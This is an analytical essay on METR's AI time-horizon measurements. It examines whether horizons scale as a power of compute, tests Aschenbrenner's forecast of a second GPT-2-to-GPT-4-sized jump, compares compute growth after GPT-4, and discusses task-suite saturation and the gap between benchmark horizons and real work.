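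The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, so the larger ones had too little for their size. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%. The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, similar to the range from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and they measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. They don't regard the result as decisive.

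### Why a power law is plausible

A straight line on such a plot is a power law, in which multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the horizon by another fixed factor. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple mechanism that would produce one. As in Ord's half-life model, a task is a chain of independent steps and a single error ruins it. If the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, the number of steps *n* at which it succeeds half the time is:

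*n* ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε

With a 1% error rate, the model can complete 69 steps, and with a quarter of that rate, four times as many. If the error rate falls as a power of training compute, as prediction error in language models does, the horizon rises as a power of compute.

The SWAA scores allow a crude check. Under the exact version of the formula, GPT-2's 60% error rate and GPT-4's 2% imply a 45-fold increase in the number of steps, compared with METR's 88-fold or 135-fold increase in horizon. But one more right or wrong answer from GPT-4 could move the result as low as about 26-fold or as high as about 180-fold, so the check rules out very little. The mechanism also assumes a constant failure rate, an assumption Ord has since dropped.

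Whitfill and colleagues reach a power law by another route, which also includes better algorithms. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model's horizon depends on effective compute.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, and experiments need compute too. After a short adjustment, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute.
3. Horizons and total research compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025.
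4. Both rates can stay constant only if the horizon is a power of effective compute. The growth rate of horizons is therefore proportional to that of compute, and halving one halves the other.

Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly equal rates. They counted all the compute OpenAI used for research and development, including experiments, and estimated it by converting from dollars. Training compute alone grew about 8-fold a year between GPT-2 and GPT-4, while the horizon grew only 3.3-fold. An exponent measured with one kind of compute therefore doesn't apply to the other.

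The third step is weaker now, because horizons on METR's revised suite grew faster after 2023 than before. The second step depends on the assumption that compute, rather than the number or skill of researchers, limits progress. That assumption would be false if AI systems did much of the research. In November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted assessment that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

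### The forecasting argument

The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 became the basis of a popular forecast that increasing compute by a similar amount again would bring a similar gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027.

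His argument needs four premises:

- Effective compute grew by about five orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4.
- That growth caused most of the gain, with help from what he called "unhobbling", which means getting more use out of a model by training it to follow instructions, letting it reason in writing or giving it tools.
- Effective compute would grow by a similar amount in the following four years.
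- Equal growth in effective compute brings equal gains in ability.

Time horizons give "a similar gain" a definite size, which the comparison with schoolchildren doesn't. If doublings are the right unit, a second jump of the same size would multiply GPT-4's horizon by another 88 or 135. With a separate estimate of compute growth, one can then check whether equal growth in compute brought equal gains. Horizons alone can't test either claim about how fast compute grows or separate the causes of a gain.

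### The second jump

A second 88-fold increase, starting from GPT-4's revised horizon of 3.5 minutes, would give 308 minutes, or about five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, reached 320 minutes on METR's revised suite. It came out 986 days after GPT-4, which came out 1,489 days after GPT-2. The second jump therefore took about a third less time than the first, and came more than a year before Aschenbrenner's date.

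The finishing date is inexact because Opus 4.5's confidence interval runs from 49 to 208 times GPT-4's estimate. On the original suite, the jump wasn't complete. Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes, 54 times GPT-4's 5.4 minutes, but a 135-fold increase would have required about 12 hours.

METR's March 2026 correction also changes the date slightly. Gregory Lewis gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes, which is probably the corrected value. GPT-4's horizon should rise slightly, and 4 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found using a common slope, is a reasonable guess. The first jump would then be 100-fold, and a second jump of the same size would have to reach 400 minutes. Opus 4.5 falls short of that, but Claude Opus 4.6 easily passed it in February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours. That was about 1,060 days after GPT-4, so the second jump is still much quicker than the first.

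A more serious problem is that the second jump crosses most of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3.5 to 30 minutes accounts for 3.1 of its 6.5 doublings, while the first jump covered only the part from 2 to 3.5 minutes, or about 0.8 doublings. Nearly half of the second jump may therefore have required little improvement in the model.

A stricter comparison counts only doublings outside the flat stretch. The first jump has about 5.6 of these. Another 5.6 doublings from 30 minutes would reach roughly 24 hours, far beyond Opus 4.5 and twice the estimate for Opus 4.6. METR's results from November 2026 put the best models past 24 hours, within 1,350 days of GPT-4. By this count, the second jump was only slightly faster than the first, assuming that a doubling from one hour to two is as hard as one from 10 seconds to 20.

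### Did compute grow as much after GPT-4?

The number of operations used in training grew 5,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Almost certainly, no later model has repeated that increase, which would take 10²⁹ FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, five times GPT-4's training compute, was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the 1 to 5 gigawatt data-centre campuses that companies were planning for 2030 could support training runs of between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

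Anthropic hasn't disclosed the compute behind Opus 4.5. Suppose it was between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 5 to 50 times GPT-4's. Adding 2.7 years of algorithmic progress at the same rates as before gives a growth in effective compute of about 100-fold to 1,500-fold:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5,000-fold | 5- to 50-fold (assumed) |
| Effective compute, orders of magnitude | 5.6 to 5.9 | 2.0 to 3.2 |
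| Horizon | 88- to 135-fold | 91-fold |
| Horizon per tenfold effective compute | 2.1- to 2.4-fold | 4- to 10-fold |

The predicted second jump therefore happened without the increase in compute that was expected to cause it. Either each tenfold increase in compute now lengthens the time horizon much more than before, or the usual estimates of algorithmic progress leave out something that became important after 2023.

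Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with outcome-based rewards, is the obvious candidate to explain the faster progress, and Kwa and colleagues also suspected it. Developers began to use it heavily for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on several measures and dated the change to the release of these models in 2024. The analysis relies mostly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they run, which a count of training operations leaves out. Part of the apparent gain also comes from the flat stretch.

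Size alone seems to have contributed less. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted that developers had already finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but that none had brought a very large jump. He had thought large runs and more reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The best model at that point, GPT-5, had a horizon of a little over two hours on the original suite. He put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer history.

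Aschenbrenner's broader argument holds up better than the simple version about compute, because he also expected gains from unhobbling, by which he meant reasoning and tool use. But including unhobbling makes the argument harder to test, because nobody has a measure of it that would let a forecaster say in advance how much would equal the amount between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

### Why METR needed longer tasks

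By spring 2026 METR's task suite was nearly too easy to measure the best models. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

To measure a 16-hour horizon, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that, including longer ones that the model fails. The revised suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR has human completion times for only 5 of them and estimated the length of the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less.

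When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data do very little to limit how far right the fitted curve can move. For example, Cotra gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, and the upper end is longer than any task in the suite. That upper limit is more than twelve times the lower one, compared with about four times for GPT-4. A few results on long tasks could change such an estimate by many hours.

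On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results, from a suite with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is almost 700 times GPT-4's and about 60,000 times GPT-2's. These ratios are rougher than the earlier ones because they combine results from different suites.

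The new figure fits the older measurements fairly well. Doubling Opus 4.5's 320 minutes every 3.6 months for a year gives a little over 50 hours. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and a consistent error in them would shift the newest horizons by the same factor.

Forecasters who extended the earlier trend expected shorter horizons. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. The older rate of growth would have given a little under 20 hours. Whitfill and colleagues projected that models would reach a one-month horizon in 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate, and in 2033 if it slowed as OpenAI's own projections implied. A month of work is 167 hours, about two doublings from 40 hours. If each doubling took 3.6 months, models would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027.

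### Work that needs judgement

METR's new suite also includes open-ended tasks that a program can't grade. In one, models had to design an evaluation of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. METR staff scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas all models a year earlier were clearly below it. The suite has few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

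Tests on real work give similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. OpenAI also reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its staff give them than on tasks like those in METR's original suite.

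The largest claimed gap comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. Faisal gives the resulting horizons at an 80% success rate as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours.

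Naam compared the internal figures with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not with horizons METR had measured, so an error in the conversion would change those multiples. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's in ways other than messiness, and staff may ask for things that no model or person could deliver. Naam discusses both objections in the essay.

When comparing models, the trend in the gap matters more than its size. If every model's horizon were 33 times shorter on real work, the ratio between any two models would stay the same. But Naam finds that the gap roughly tripled between June and the autumn of 2026, so horizons on real work grew much more slowly than those extrapolated from METR's tasks. A second 88-fold jump on automatically scored software tasks could then correspond to a much smaller jump in the work that companies give their models. Nobody collected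 such data for GPT-2 or GPT-4, so the same check isn't possible for the first jump.
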